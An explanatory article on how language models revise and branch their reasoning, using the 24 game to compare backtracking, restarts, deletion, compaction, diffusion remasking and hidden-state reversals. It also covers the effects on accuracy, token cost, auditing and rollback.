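# Revision and branching in machine reasoning: effects on answer quality, auditing and rollback

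## What are revision and branching in machine reasoning?

Revision and branching are two ways for a language model to depart from a single line of written reasoning. In revision, the model changes, retracts or deletes a step or answer it has already written. In branching, the model writes several continuations from the same point, and then the model or a program around it turns them into one answer. Both take computing time and can change how often the answer is right. They also complicate the record that someone might later use to reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

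### How a model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

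Each factor depends only on what is to its left. A model's context is the text it can use while producing the next token, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares to a memory.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Writing it down lets the model use the result of one step in the next. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the chain as hidden computation turned into a public sequence of tokens that the model can reuse.

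Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with an unusually simple reward. Half the reward was for a correct final answer and half was for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags, so none of it depended on the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition (the AIME) still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought grew longer and came to include checks and second attempts that nobody had explicitly taught.

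*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that, at run time, a reasoning model writes its chain of thought until it produces a marker that ends the thinking, then writes the answer with both the question and the chain in its context. The context includes the whole chain, even any wrong turns.

In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) describe one step of text generation as a function that takes the text (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns it with one more token. They call the process "write-once" because the function cannot remove tokens. When a model writes "no, that is wrong", it adds those words to its context, but the wrong step remains there too.

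### One puzzle, laid out three ways

The 24 game gives four numbers and asks for a formula that uses each of them exactly once, with the four basic operations, and comes to 24. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. The opening move can combine any of six pairs in six ways (a sum, a product, two differences, two quotients), which makes 36 openings and, counting duplicates, 3,888 complete sequences of three moves. A straight chain that succeeds looks like this:

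```
13 − 9 = 4      (left: 4, 4, 10)
10 − 4 = 6      (left: 4, 6)
 4 × 6 = 24
```

As a single formula, that is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Suppose the model instead starts with 9 + 4 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. 13 + 13 − 10 is 16, 13 + 13 + 10 is 36, (13 − 10) × 13 is 39, and the remaining combinations fail too. A straight chain that starts this way can only end in a wrong answer or a false equation.

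In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder games. It solved 4.0% of them on average with a chain of thought, compared with 7.3% when it wrote the formula directly. About 60% of the chains could no longer reach a solution after the first move, such as "4 + 9". These results are for a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones, but they clearly show how one early choice can settle the outcome when a model doesn't tend to go back and change it.

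A chain that backtracks does go back. Backtracking is revision that returns to an earlier point and continues differently from there:

```
 9 + 4 = 13     (left: 10, 13, 13)
13 + 13 − 10 = 16,  13 + 13 + 10 = 36,  (13 − 10) × 13 = 39
No way to 24. Back to 4, 9, 10, 13.
13 − 9 = 4      (left: 4, 4, 10)
10 − 4 = 6      (left: 4, 6)
 4 × 6 = 24
```

The same work also fits a tree with two branches, where a branch is one of several continuations from the same point:

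```
4, 9, 10, 13
 ├─ A:   9 + 4 = 13  (left: 10, 13, 13)  →  no way to 24
 └─ B:  13 − 9 = 4   (left: 4, 4, 10)    →  10 − 4 = 6  →  4 × 6 = 24
```

The last two layouts contain the same arithmetic but differ in what the model can read. In the backtracking chain, the model writes 13 − 9 = 4 with the failed attempt directly above it, while in the tree, branch B's context holds only the four numbers and B's own lines. Real traces can be converted from one layout to the other in the same way. (A trace is the full stored text of one run's reasoning, including steps later dropped.) *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints a DeepSeek-R1 trace on the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, in which the model makes a series of failed attempts before it reaches 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The paper then presents an adapted version as eight short trials under three headings.

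### Retracting, deleting and starting afresh

In ordinary generation, a model can revise its reasoning only by writing a retraction. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait" and restarted the derivation, but the first attempt remained in the text. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that models reached the right answer more often when failed branches were removed from the traces they continued.

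Actually deleting text takes more than next-token prediction, because something has to edit the context. In PENCIL, the model puts markers around a piece of side work and its result, and a fixed rule then deletes the work and keeps the result. In *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model specifies the beginning and end of a useless passage, and a small program cuts it. In *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), each step occupies one of a fixed number of slots, and a new step in an occupied slot replaces the earlier one. In the puzzle, any of these methods could leave a context with no record that the model tried 9 + 4.

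Deleting a bad step can leave its influence in place, because the model had that step in its context when it wrote whatever came between the step and the deletion. If the model noted "sums look hopeless here" after its failed opening, and a program then removed only the opening, the note would remain and continue to influence the work even though the reason for it was gone. A step deleted from the context, which is the text the model reads, may also remain in the trace, which is a log on the developer's disk, or it may be deleted from both.

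A fresh start abandons the whole chain and goes back to the question. Models seldom do this on their own. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models restarted in 0.5% of cases before training, and raised the rate above 30% with a reward that favored restarting whenever the current chain looked worse than a new one. In the 24 game with the bad opening, a fresh start is the same as a backtrack because the error is in the first line. If the error comes after forty sound steps, a fresh start discards those steps too.

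### Where branches come from

The simplest branches are independent attempts. The model gets the same question several times and completes each chain of reasoning without access to the others. A program can then return the most frequent answer, a procedure called self-consistency. Because the attempts are independent, they may all start with the same step, such as 9 + 4.

Alternatively, an outside program can store the tree and run the search. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the program prompted GPT-4 to propose next moves, prompted it again to rate each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five positions at every step. This method solved 74% of the games but required many more calls to the model per game.

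More recently, developers have trained models to decide for themselves when to branch. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write an outline of separate tasks whenever its reasoning could be divided. The surrounding software sends each task back to the model as a separate request, waits for all these threads to finish, joins their texts and lets the model continue. Threads cannot refer to one another while they are running.

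Zhang and colleagues divide these forks into subtasks and trials. Subtasks are branches whose results are all needed. Once the plan in the puzzle is to make a 6 and a 4, for example, one branch can work out 10 − 4 and another 13 − 9. Trials are alternative attempts, such as branches A and B in the tree above, and only one has to succeed. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up 65.5% of the steps that could run in parallel for DeepSeek-V4 and 76.1% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is less reliable because OpenAI hides the original reasoning, so the count is based on summaries.

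However branches arise, a merge turns them into one answer by voting, selecting a branch or writing a new answer from them. The merge also determines what happens to failed branches. A program that selects branch B can drop branch A altogether. In Parason, by contrast, the software copies the text of every trial into the context that follows, so a failed branch, like a retracted step, remains in the context the model uses to continue writing.

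### Measuring correctness, cost and delay

Accuracy is the share of problems that a system answers correctly, averaged over attempts if it makes more than one per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The two are equal when k = 1, but pass@k can be much higher when k is larger. In the GPT-4 results on the 24 game, for example, a single chain of thought had 4.0% accuracy, while at least one of 100 chains was correct in 49% of games.

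If GPT-4 had the same independent 4% chance of solving every game on each attempt, 100 attempts would have solved about 98% of the games at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 49% because the successes clustered in some games, while GPT-4 failed every attempt at others. Pass@k also credits a system with correct answers even if it has no way to identify them. When Yao and colleagues took the most frequent answer from the 100 chains, the success rate was 9.0%. Finding the remaining correct answers requires a verifier, a program or model that scores a step or an answer. A few lines of code can check answers to the 24 game, but many questions that people put to these models have no such check.

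Cost and delay need separate measures. Total tokens are all the tokens generated across all branches, and they stand for cost. The critical path is the longest sequence of tokens that the model must generate one after another, and it stands for delay. Take three branches of 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens that run side by side:

- total tokens: 400 + 600 + 1,000 = 2,000
- critical path: 1,000, the length of the longest branch

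Lian and colleagues express the saving as 1 − (longest ÷ total), which here gives 1 − 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5. A single backtracking chain with the same text would have a total and a critical path of 2,000 tokens each. Text before the fork and after the merge adds to both, so a shared opening of 200 tokens and a merge of 100 would bring the total to 2,300 and the critical path to 1,300. *Second Thought* (2026) points out that the merge has to wait for the slowest branch, so finishing the 400-token branch early saves no time.

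Measured savings are smaller than this example suggests. On the 2024 AIME problems, ThreadWeaver generated about 21,100 tokens per problem, against 19,400 for a comparable model that wrote everything in one line. Its critical path was 16,900 tokens, so it wrote 9% more but had a 13% shorter critical path. In a test on 50 other mathematics problems, the average time fell from 162 to 142 seconds when four processors shared the threads. Branching can also reduce both token use and running time. The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which writes one chain first and then forks from chosen points along it, used 7–30% fewer tokens and 38–57% less running time than ordinary parallel attempts.

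### What an auditor wants to know, and what a rollback restores

An auditor here is anyone who has to establish afterwards how an answer came about. Auditors want to know what the model tried, what it dropped and when, which of the dropped text was still available to it as it wrote the answer, and what selected the winning branch. If the record of the 24 game contains only branch B, it looks like a straight chain, and a reader would conclude that the model went directly to 13 − 9. This does no harm in a puzzle, because anybody can check the formula, but an auditor reviewing a loan decision may need to see the line of reasoning that the system discarded.

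Even a complete record would not establish faithfulness, or how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* cautions that a trace can be wrong or causally unfaithful, and that later computation may not use it. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, classify systems by whether their reasoning is direct, chained or branching, and warn that these labels guarantee neither correctness nor faithfulness.

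To try to undo a mistake, a system can roll a run back to a checkpoint, a state it saved earlier, and discard what came after. When a model reasons only in text, the state is that text and is easy to restore. In the example, all four numbers become available again and the step 9 + 4 is gone. Rollback is harder for an agent, a model that can also act through tools such as a mail program or a payment service, because a tool call can have a side effect, a change outside the model's context. If branch A had emailed its wrong answer to a customer before the system dropped the branch, restoring the text would leave the email in the customer's inbox, and the restored context would contain no record of it.

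## How does a model revise reasoning it has already written?

The simplest way for a model to revise its reasoning is to write a retraction and continue from an earlier step. Other methods rely on an external program that prompts the model for a critique, cuts the context or submits the question again from scratch. Diffusion models, which do not write from left to right, can blank out a word and fill it in again. A model that reasons in its hidden states can change its leading answer without writing anything.

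### Backtracking in writing

When a model playing the 24 game writes "No way to 24", those words become part of its context and make it more likely to go back to the four original numbers. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), the most common marker of such a turn back in the DeepSeek-R1 models is "wait". Models also use phrases like "let me double-check".

DeepSeek-AI did not reward these words when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the developers drew 16 attempts at each question, gave each attempt i a reward rᵢ, and compared it with the rest of its group:

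Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the required tags, so only correctness affects their relative scores. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage A of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, within limits on how much one update can change the model.

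The model might open two attempts with 9 + 4, then in one write "wait", go back and solve the puzzle, while in the other it forces a false equation. The first attempt receives +1.73 for its whole text, including the "wait". In the same way, a "wait" in a failed attempt becomes less probable, so the model learns to write it more often only to the extent that it accompanies right answers. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs some successful attempts to start from.

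During training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, which the developers called an "aha moment". The reward does not fully explain why the reasoning chains grew longer. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

Researchers disagree about where the first retractions come from. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) collects evidence that base models, which have learned only to predict text, already produce them. These models include DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero. By contrast, another report describes self-verification emerging during reinforcement learning in a model of about a trillion parameters. However, it does not give the base model's rate of markers of self-verification, so it cannot rule out that training amplified an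 existing habit. The evidence leans towards amplification, although long training may still enable models to find some new solutions.

An experiment in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) helps to explain what the word does. The researchers gave models deliberately flawed chains of thought on school mathematics problems and added "Wait," at the end. If e is the share of cases in which the model then openly stated that something was wrong, the results fit a simple mixture:

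accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy of unstated correction with no trigger)

"Wait," helped when the model then openly retracted earlier reasoning. Otherwise, the model did about as well as with no trigger word. The researchers controlled where the word appeared but not which problems led to an open retraction, so part of the difference may come from the problems themselves.

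### Draft, critique and rewrite

Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, use a program to control when a model revises. In Self-Refine, the program prompts a model for a draft, then prompts the same model for feedback on it. The program sends the draft and feedback back to the model to get a better version, and repeats this loop until the feedback calls for no more changes or the program reaches a set limit. Reflexion revises between whole attempts. An agent tries a task, receives a signal such as a failed test, writes a short account of what went wrong, and tries again with that account in its context.

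Neither method retrains the model. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) classes both as refinement through prompting, because the feedback reaches the model only as text in its context. In the 24 game, the draft might be 9 + 4 + 13 − 10, the critique would point out that this equals 16, not 24, and the rewrite would try another formula. A calculator could supply that critique reliably. Without such a check, the same model writes both the draft and the critique, so the critique can repeat the draft's mistake.

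### Training on recorded failures

Worked solutions usually show only the successful path, so a model trained on them gets no training in how to leave a dead end. Beresnev and colleagues built a training system, Pyligent, that also trains the model on dead ends. The model writes one action at a time: a numbered step, a final answer, or a backtrack that names an earlier step and gives a reason. A checking program accepts or rejects each action, and the system stores accepted and rejected branches in one tree.

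Training begins with correct solutions, which teach the format. The model then explores from points along those solutions, and the system turns the resulting tree into new examples. A failed branch in the 24 game would become something like this:

```
Input:    0   4, 9, 10, 13
          1   9 + 4 = 13      (left: 10, 13, 13)
          2   13 + 13 = 26    (left: 10, 26)
          3   26 − 10 = 16
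Target:   backtrack to 0, because the result is not 24
```

The model should return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible, an aim that Beresnev and colleagues take from a theoretical model of learning by search. Going back one step, to 10 and 26, or two steps, to 10, 13 and 13, would leave it where no solution is possible. Going back too far would throw away good work in a longer problem. In training, exploration starts near the end of each correct solution, where little remains to be done, and the starting point gradually moves back towards the question.

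When the trained model writes a backtrack, the software checks that the named step exists and cuts the context back to it. In the main experiments, the software also inserts a note of only a few lines, which the paper calls a "trace". It gives the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the failed branch. The model learns to continue after these notes from examples that pair a note with a correct next step, but it doesn't learn to write them.

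The clearest test used maze-like graphs in which the model could see only the moves available from its current position, and a legal move could lead to a dead end several moves later. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 3.8% of these graphs after training only on correct paths and 76.5% after Pyligent training. Of its backtracks, 47.7% returned to the exact step where the failed branch began. The larger Qwen3-4B went from solving 65% of 4×4 Sudokus of mixed difficulty to solving 82%, and from solving 29% of block-stacking puzzles to solving 50%.

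It is less clear how much of this comes from backtracking. On 25.2% of all block-stacking test tasks, the Pyligent model succeeded and the model trained only on correct solutions failed, but only about one in nine of those successes included a backtrack. Its larger and more varied set of training examples probably explains much of the rest. The untrained model backtracked 114 times per puzzle on average and solved none. In Sudoku, extra training on failed branches made backtracks more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved. All of these tasks have exact checkers, and Beresnev and colleagues caution that the method may not carry over to problems where checking is weak or slow.

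### Giving up and solving again

Pyligent needs a program that can identify a bad step, whereas Re², Wang and colleagues' method for training models to restart, needs only the correct final answer. They based Re² on an experiment with two small models, in which they cut wrong solutions off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from there. For most of these solutions, continuing from even the first 20% gave substantially lower accuracy than starting again from the question.

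For each training question, the model writes eight full solutions. A program cuts each one at a random point in its first 80%, and the model then continues each fragment eight times. The prompt allows it to give up by writing "It's better to redo the question", at which point the program ends the attempt. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. Giving up earns an estimate of the chance of success after a restart:

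reward for giving up = P(correct) × (1 − P(redo)ᴿ) ÷ (1 − P(redo))

The program estimates both probabilities from continuations of the other seven fragments, so a chain doesn't affect its own comparison. R is the number of restarts allowed, which is five in training. The fraction accounts for new attempts that may also end in a request to restart. If 30% of the other continuations are correct and 20% ask for a restart, the value of giving up is 0.3 × (1 − 0.2⁵) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.37. It is therefore better to abandon a fragment that leads to the right answer 10% of the time, but to finish one that does so 60% of the time.

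Wang and colleagues inspected examples and found that the reasons for restarting changed during training. Early in training, restarts tended to follow superficial signs, such as a chain that had nearly filled the available length. Later restarts had more to do with a poor approach or an unsound assumption. On questions that the original model could never solve, the trained model almost always requested another restart.

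Across five sets of mathematics and science questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.4% after Re² training, compared with 43.0% after DAPO, a standard method that rewards only final answers. Both methods used similar numbers of tokens in training. At test time, however, the Re² model could restart until it produced an answer, and the averages do not account for the extra tokens this used. When Wang and colleagues counted each restart as one sample and took a majority vote, Re² scored consistently higher than DAPO only beyond 64 samples and could score lower with few samples.

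### Cutting or summarizing the context

A restart clears everything after the question. PENCIL and Free(), the deletion methods described earlier, remove only chosen passages, and Pyligent removes everything after a chosen step. Each saves space and removes the failed work from the model's context. But if nothing replaces the deleted text, the model returns to the same context in which it went wrong. If it gave 9 + 4 a 60% chance the first time, it gives it 60% again. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will repeat the failed branch indefinitely.

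Pyligent's note adds a few lines to the context, which makes the model less likely to take the same branch again. Beresnev and colleagues trained and ran versions with and without notes on the mixed Sudoku puzzles, and the versions with notes solved noticeably more. Re² has no such note, so its next attempt differs only by chance.

Compaction does something similar for long runs. When the context nears its maximum length, software has a model summarize the older part, then replaces that part with the summary so the run can continue. The summary can keep a fact such as "the approach through 9 + 4 failed" while dropping the arithmetic behind it. Pyligent's software fills in a fixed form from the checker's verdict, but a compaction summary is usually free text from a model and can omit or misstate evidence that someone needs later.

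### Masking a word and filling it in again

A text-diffusion model begins with a row of masks, or blanks, and fills in several at each step, in an order based on its confidence. This takes fewer steps than writing one token at a time, but the model chooses the words within each step independently of one another, so they may conflict. *NAVIRA* (2026) notes that two well-known models of this kind, LLaDA and Dream, normally don't change a token after filling it in. Early mistakes therefore remain and distort later predictions.

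Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, adapted LLaDA so that any position in the block of text it is working on can become blank again. Their model, RemeDi, gives every position a confidence score at each step, whether or not a token is already there. It then applies one rule:

1. Rank all positions by confidence and select the top K.
2. Keep the tokens already present at the selected positions, and fill any selected blanks.
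3. Mask every other position, including any that held a token before.
4. Raise K and repeat, until K equals the length of the block.

In a block of eight tokens with four steps, K would be 2, 4, 6 and 8. If a token from the first step drops to seventh place in the third step, when K is 6, it becomes a blank again, and the model chooses a new one with more of the sentence filled in. In one example from the paper, RemeDi first wrote "left for the pies" and later replaced "left" with "used". In the last step K covers every position, so none can become blank again and any remaining error is final.

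The scores come from training on damaged text. Huang and colleagues masked some words and swapped others for random ones, then trained the model to score intact words high and random replacements low. For a masked position, the target score was the probability the model gave to the correct word. At the midpoint of the damage schedule, half the words were masked and another 5% were wrong. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on final answers.

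Ranking can remove a position's token because other positions scored higher, even if its own score was good. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) tests each position separately instead. The method needs no extra training and masks an earlier token when the model's current probability for it falls below 0.7. To prevent endless loops, it masks each position at most three times and no more than half of the eligible positions in one step.

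Yao compared this masking rule with direct editing, in which the model immediately overwrites a doubtful token. A wrong replacement can distort the model's predictions for nearby tokens, a risk that leaving a blank avoids. On LLaDA2.1-mini, masking scored higher than editing on 15 of 17 benchmarks, but ten of the 17 differences were smaller than one percentage point. The largest gain, 3.66 points on a programming test, amounts to six problems out of 164. Masking also required 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes through the model.

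### Reversals in hidden states

Some models do their intermediate work in hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers, and write only the answer. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one such model, the 3.5-billion-parameter HUGINN-0125, which sends its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its output layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction. Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions, with the options in 25 orders, and recorded the probability of every option after each pass.

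They counted a reversal when three conditions held:

- one answer led for at least three passes in a row;
- a different answer later led for at least three passes in a row;
- that second answer was also the final one.

For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm". When the wrong options were plausible, 32% of runs contained a reversal. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct in 52%.

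Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in runs with a reversal but do not say whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. A relative difference seems more likely. Accuracy in runs with a reversal must be about 52%, since a reversal always ends on the final answer. A difference of 34 points would therefore put accuracy in the other runs at about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative difference would put it at about 39%.

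The paper presents the accuracy gap between runs with and without a reversal as the result of revising, but the gap is a correlation, because nobody made the model reverse in some runs and prevented it in others. Reversals may be more common on questions with one plausible wrong option and a right answer the model can find than on questions where it can only guess. The definition of a reversal also excludes runs in which the leading answer keeps changing and never holds for three passes. These runs fall into the comparison group and may well lower its accuracy.

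The abandoned answers are somewhat better evidence. Cui and Ye's breakdown of them adds up to 100% and includes no correct ones, which suggests that stopping these runs before the reversal would not have helped. Measuring the effect properly would require blocking or inducing reversals on the same questions. The finding also comes from one small model and a set of questions written for the study.

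### What each kind of revision leaves behind

When a model backtracks in writing, the retraction stays in the text as a record of the change. With the other methods, the trace is complete only if the surrounding software saves what it deletes, overwrites or never outputs.

| Method | What changes | What the model can still read | What survives in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written backtracking | The text that follows the error | The failed step and the retraction | Both |
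| Self-Refine | The whole answer | The draft and the critique | Every version, if the program stores each call |
| Reflexion | The next attempt | The written account of the failure | Earlier attempts, if the program stores them |
| Pyligent with notes | Everything after the chosen step | The steps before the cut and a short note | The note; the failed branch only if the software logs it |
| Re² | The whole chain | The question alone | Abandoned chains only if the software keeps them |
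| Deleting a passage | The chosen passage | The remaining text, including anything the passage influenced | The passage only if the software logs it |
| Compaction | The older part of the context | The summary and the recent text | The summary; the original only if the software saves it |
| Diffusion remasking | Individual tokens | The current text, with blanks | The final tokens; earlier ones only if the software logs each step |
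| Hidden-state reversal | The leading answer | The current hidden state | Nothing, unless someone decodes and stores the intermediate states |

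## Does revising an answer make it more accurate?

Revision raises accuracy when it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · c − a · h

Suppose revision corrects 10% of wrong answers (c) and spoils 3% of right ones (h). If 50% of first answers are right, revision raises accuracy by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 percentage points. If 80% are right, it lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, because 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4. Both rates are the same in the two cases, but at 80% the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

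*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) rearranges the formula to show that revision raises accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is greater than h × a ÷ (1 − a), where h is the share of right answers it spoils and a is the share of first answers that are right. The factor a ÷ (1 − a) is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a revision step that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every mistake. The formula is exact for any set of questions if the same rule scores the first and revised answers. It doesn't predict c or h, which depend on the model, the questions and the instruction to revise.

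Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out c and h. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that the model could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

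### What reasoning models gain after a first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their chain of thought and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking adds. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500) and collected 3,427 traces per model.

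A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and listed every line that gave a candidate answer, or a value one trivial step away from it, such as a whole number when the question asks for its last three digits. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Human reviewers checked 426 candidates and judged about 94% of the extractions correct. Switching to another extraction model or prompt hardly changed where the first candidate appeared.

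Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. They report that this text took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, but their table of average token counts gives a somewhat lower range, about 15–41%.

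The gain looks larger as a share of the initial errors. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, which removed nearly a fifth of its errors. On the easier Math500 problems, its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which removed two-thirds of its errors, but on AIME 2024 it rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%. The models also tended to reflect more on easy problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on Math500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. Some of the measured gain may be an artefact, because if the extraction model mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, the trace appears to contain a wrong first answer and a later correction.

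An early-stopping experiment gives stronger evidence that reflection has some effect, because it tests how accuracy changes when reflections are removed. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and ended the reasoning at the first one. This used 29.9% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, about as much as reflection had added. They then trained another small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. If it predicted a benefit, they let the reasoning continue to the third candidate. This used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With other settings, the loss ranged from 1 point with 12.0% fewer tokens to 8.12 points with 40.7% fewer.

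### Why reflective traces make good training data

Models trained on long traces improve a great deal, even though the reflections in those traces seldom change an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets, "cut-at-1" to "cut-at-6", by cutting the traces at the first through sixth candidate answer and having the original model write a final answer from there. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces contained fewer questions, with 3,405 in cut-at-6 and 6,754 in cut-at-1.

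They trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on cut-at-6 than on cut-at-1. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflections for only 0.3, although the cut-at-6 models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. Reflections contributed more when the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, accounting for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain, or about 30%.

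Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a trace with many reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem, which helps the trained model get it right the first time. A simpler possible explanation also needs to be ruled out, since the training traces mostly repeated a right answer and so offered few examples of correcting a wrong one.

The researchers built five more training sets, in which 0% to 100% of the traces contained a real correction. The share of traces with corrections made little difference. After a wrong candidate answer, the trained models had a 3.6% to 5.9% chance of giving a correct one next, and accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points for either model. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy mainly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training and found that first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while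 the contribution of reflections rose by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

### Repairs before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method does not count repairs that a model makes before it states any answer. Suppose a model playing the 24 game tries 9 + 4, sees that this won't lead to 24, and backtracks to find (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The trace contains only one candidate answer, which is correct, so the method records a successful first try despite the backtracking.

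Much of a model's revision could happen before its first candidate answer, where the experiments do not count it. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens up to its first candidate and 3,558 after it. The experiments therefore show that models gain little from reconsidering a complete answer, but do not measure how much they gain from reconsidering a step.

Some evidence suggests that training makes models more responsive to mistakes in unfinished work. *Inherited, Not Invented* inserted errors into partial solutions and recorded how often the model continued with "Wait". Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the partial solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model became better at distinguishing the two cases, but it also raised more false alarms, and writing "Wait" does not guarantee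 that it then repairs the error.

### Early repairs and late bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied revision throughout a trace in *The Shape of Overthinking*. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored every line from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a backtrack. The researchers then grouped backtracks that started within 500 words of each other into "bursts".

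The table gives their results for moderate backtracks, which they define with thresholds of 20, 30 and 40. Ranges show how the result changes with the threshold.

| | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median position of the first backtrack, in words | about 2,000 | about 3,000 | about 1,700 | about 2,500 |
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93.0–95.8% | 99.8–99.9% | 94.1–95.8% | 99.8% |
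| Bursts of two or more backtracks per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth is a backtrack | 4.0–5.0% | 21.3–24.7% | 2.7–3.4% | 13.0–15.1% |

Almost every trace contained a backtrack, and correct traces had their first one earlier. An early, isolated backtrack is therefore not a sign that the answer is wrong. Wrong traces continued to backtrack until near the end, and their backtracks came in clusters. Wrong traces were also longer, with a median of 14,898 words on AIME 2024 compared with 5,752 for correct traces. Comparing traces at the same relative position removes some of the effect of length, but the difference in backtracking remains. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks in 11 other combinations of model and question set.

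None of this shows that late revision causes errors. A model that can't find a workable approach will probably keep changing course and also end with a wrong answer, so the lack of an approach would explain both. Differences in difficulty between problems can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90 of 100 traces and a hard one in 30 of 100, and revises late in 10% of its traces on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, whether or not the trace is correct. Late revision then has no effect on accuracy on either problem, yet it appears in 24 of the 120 correct traces (20%) and 36 of the 80 wrong ones (45%).

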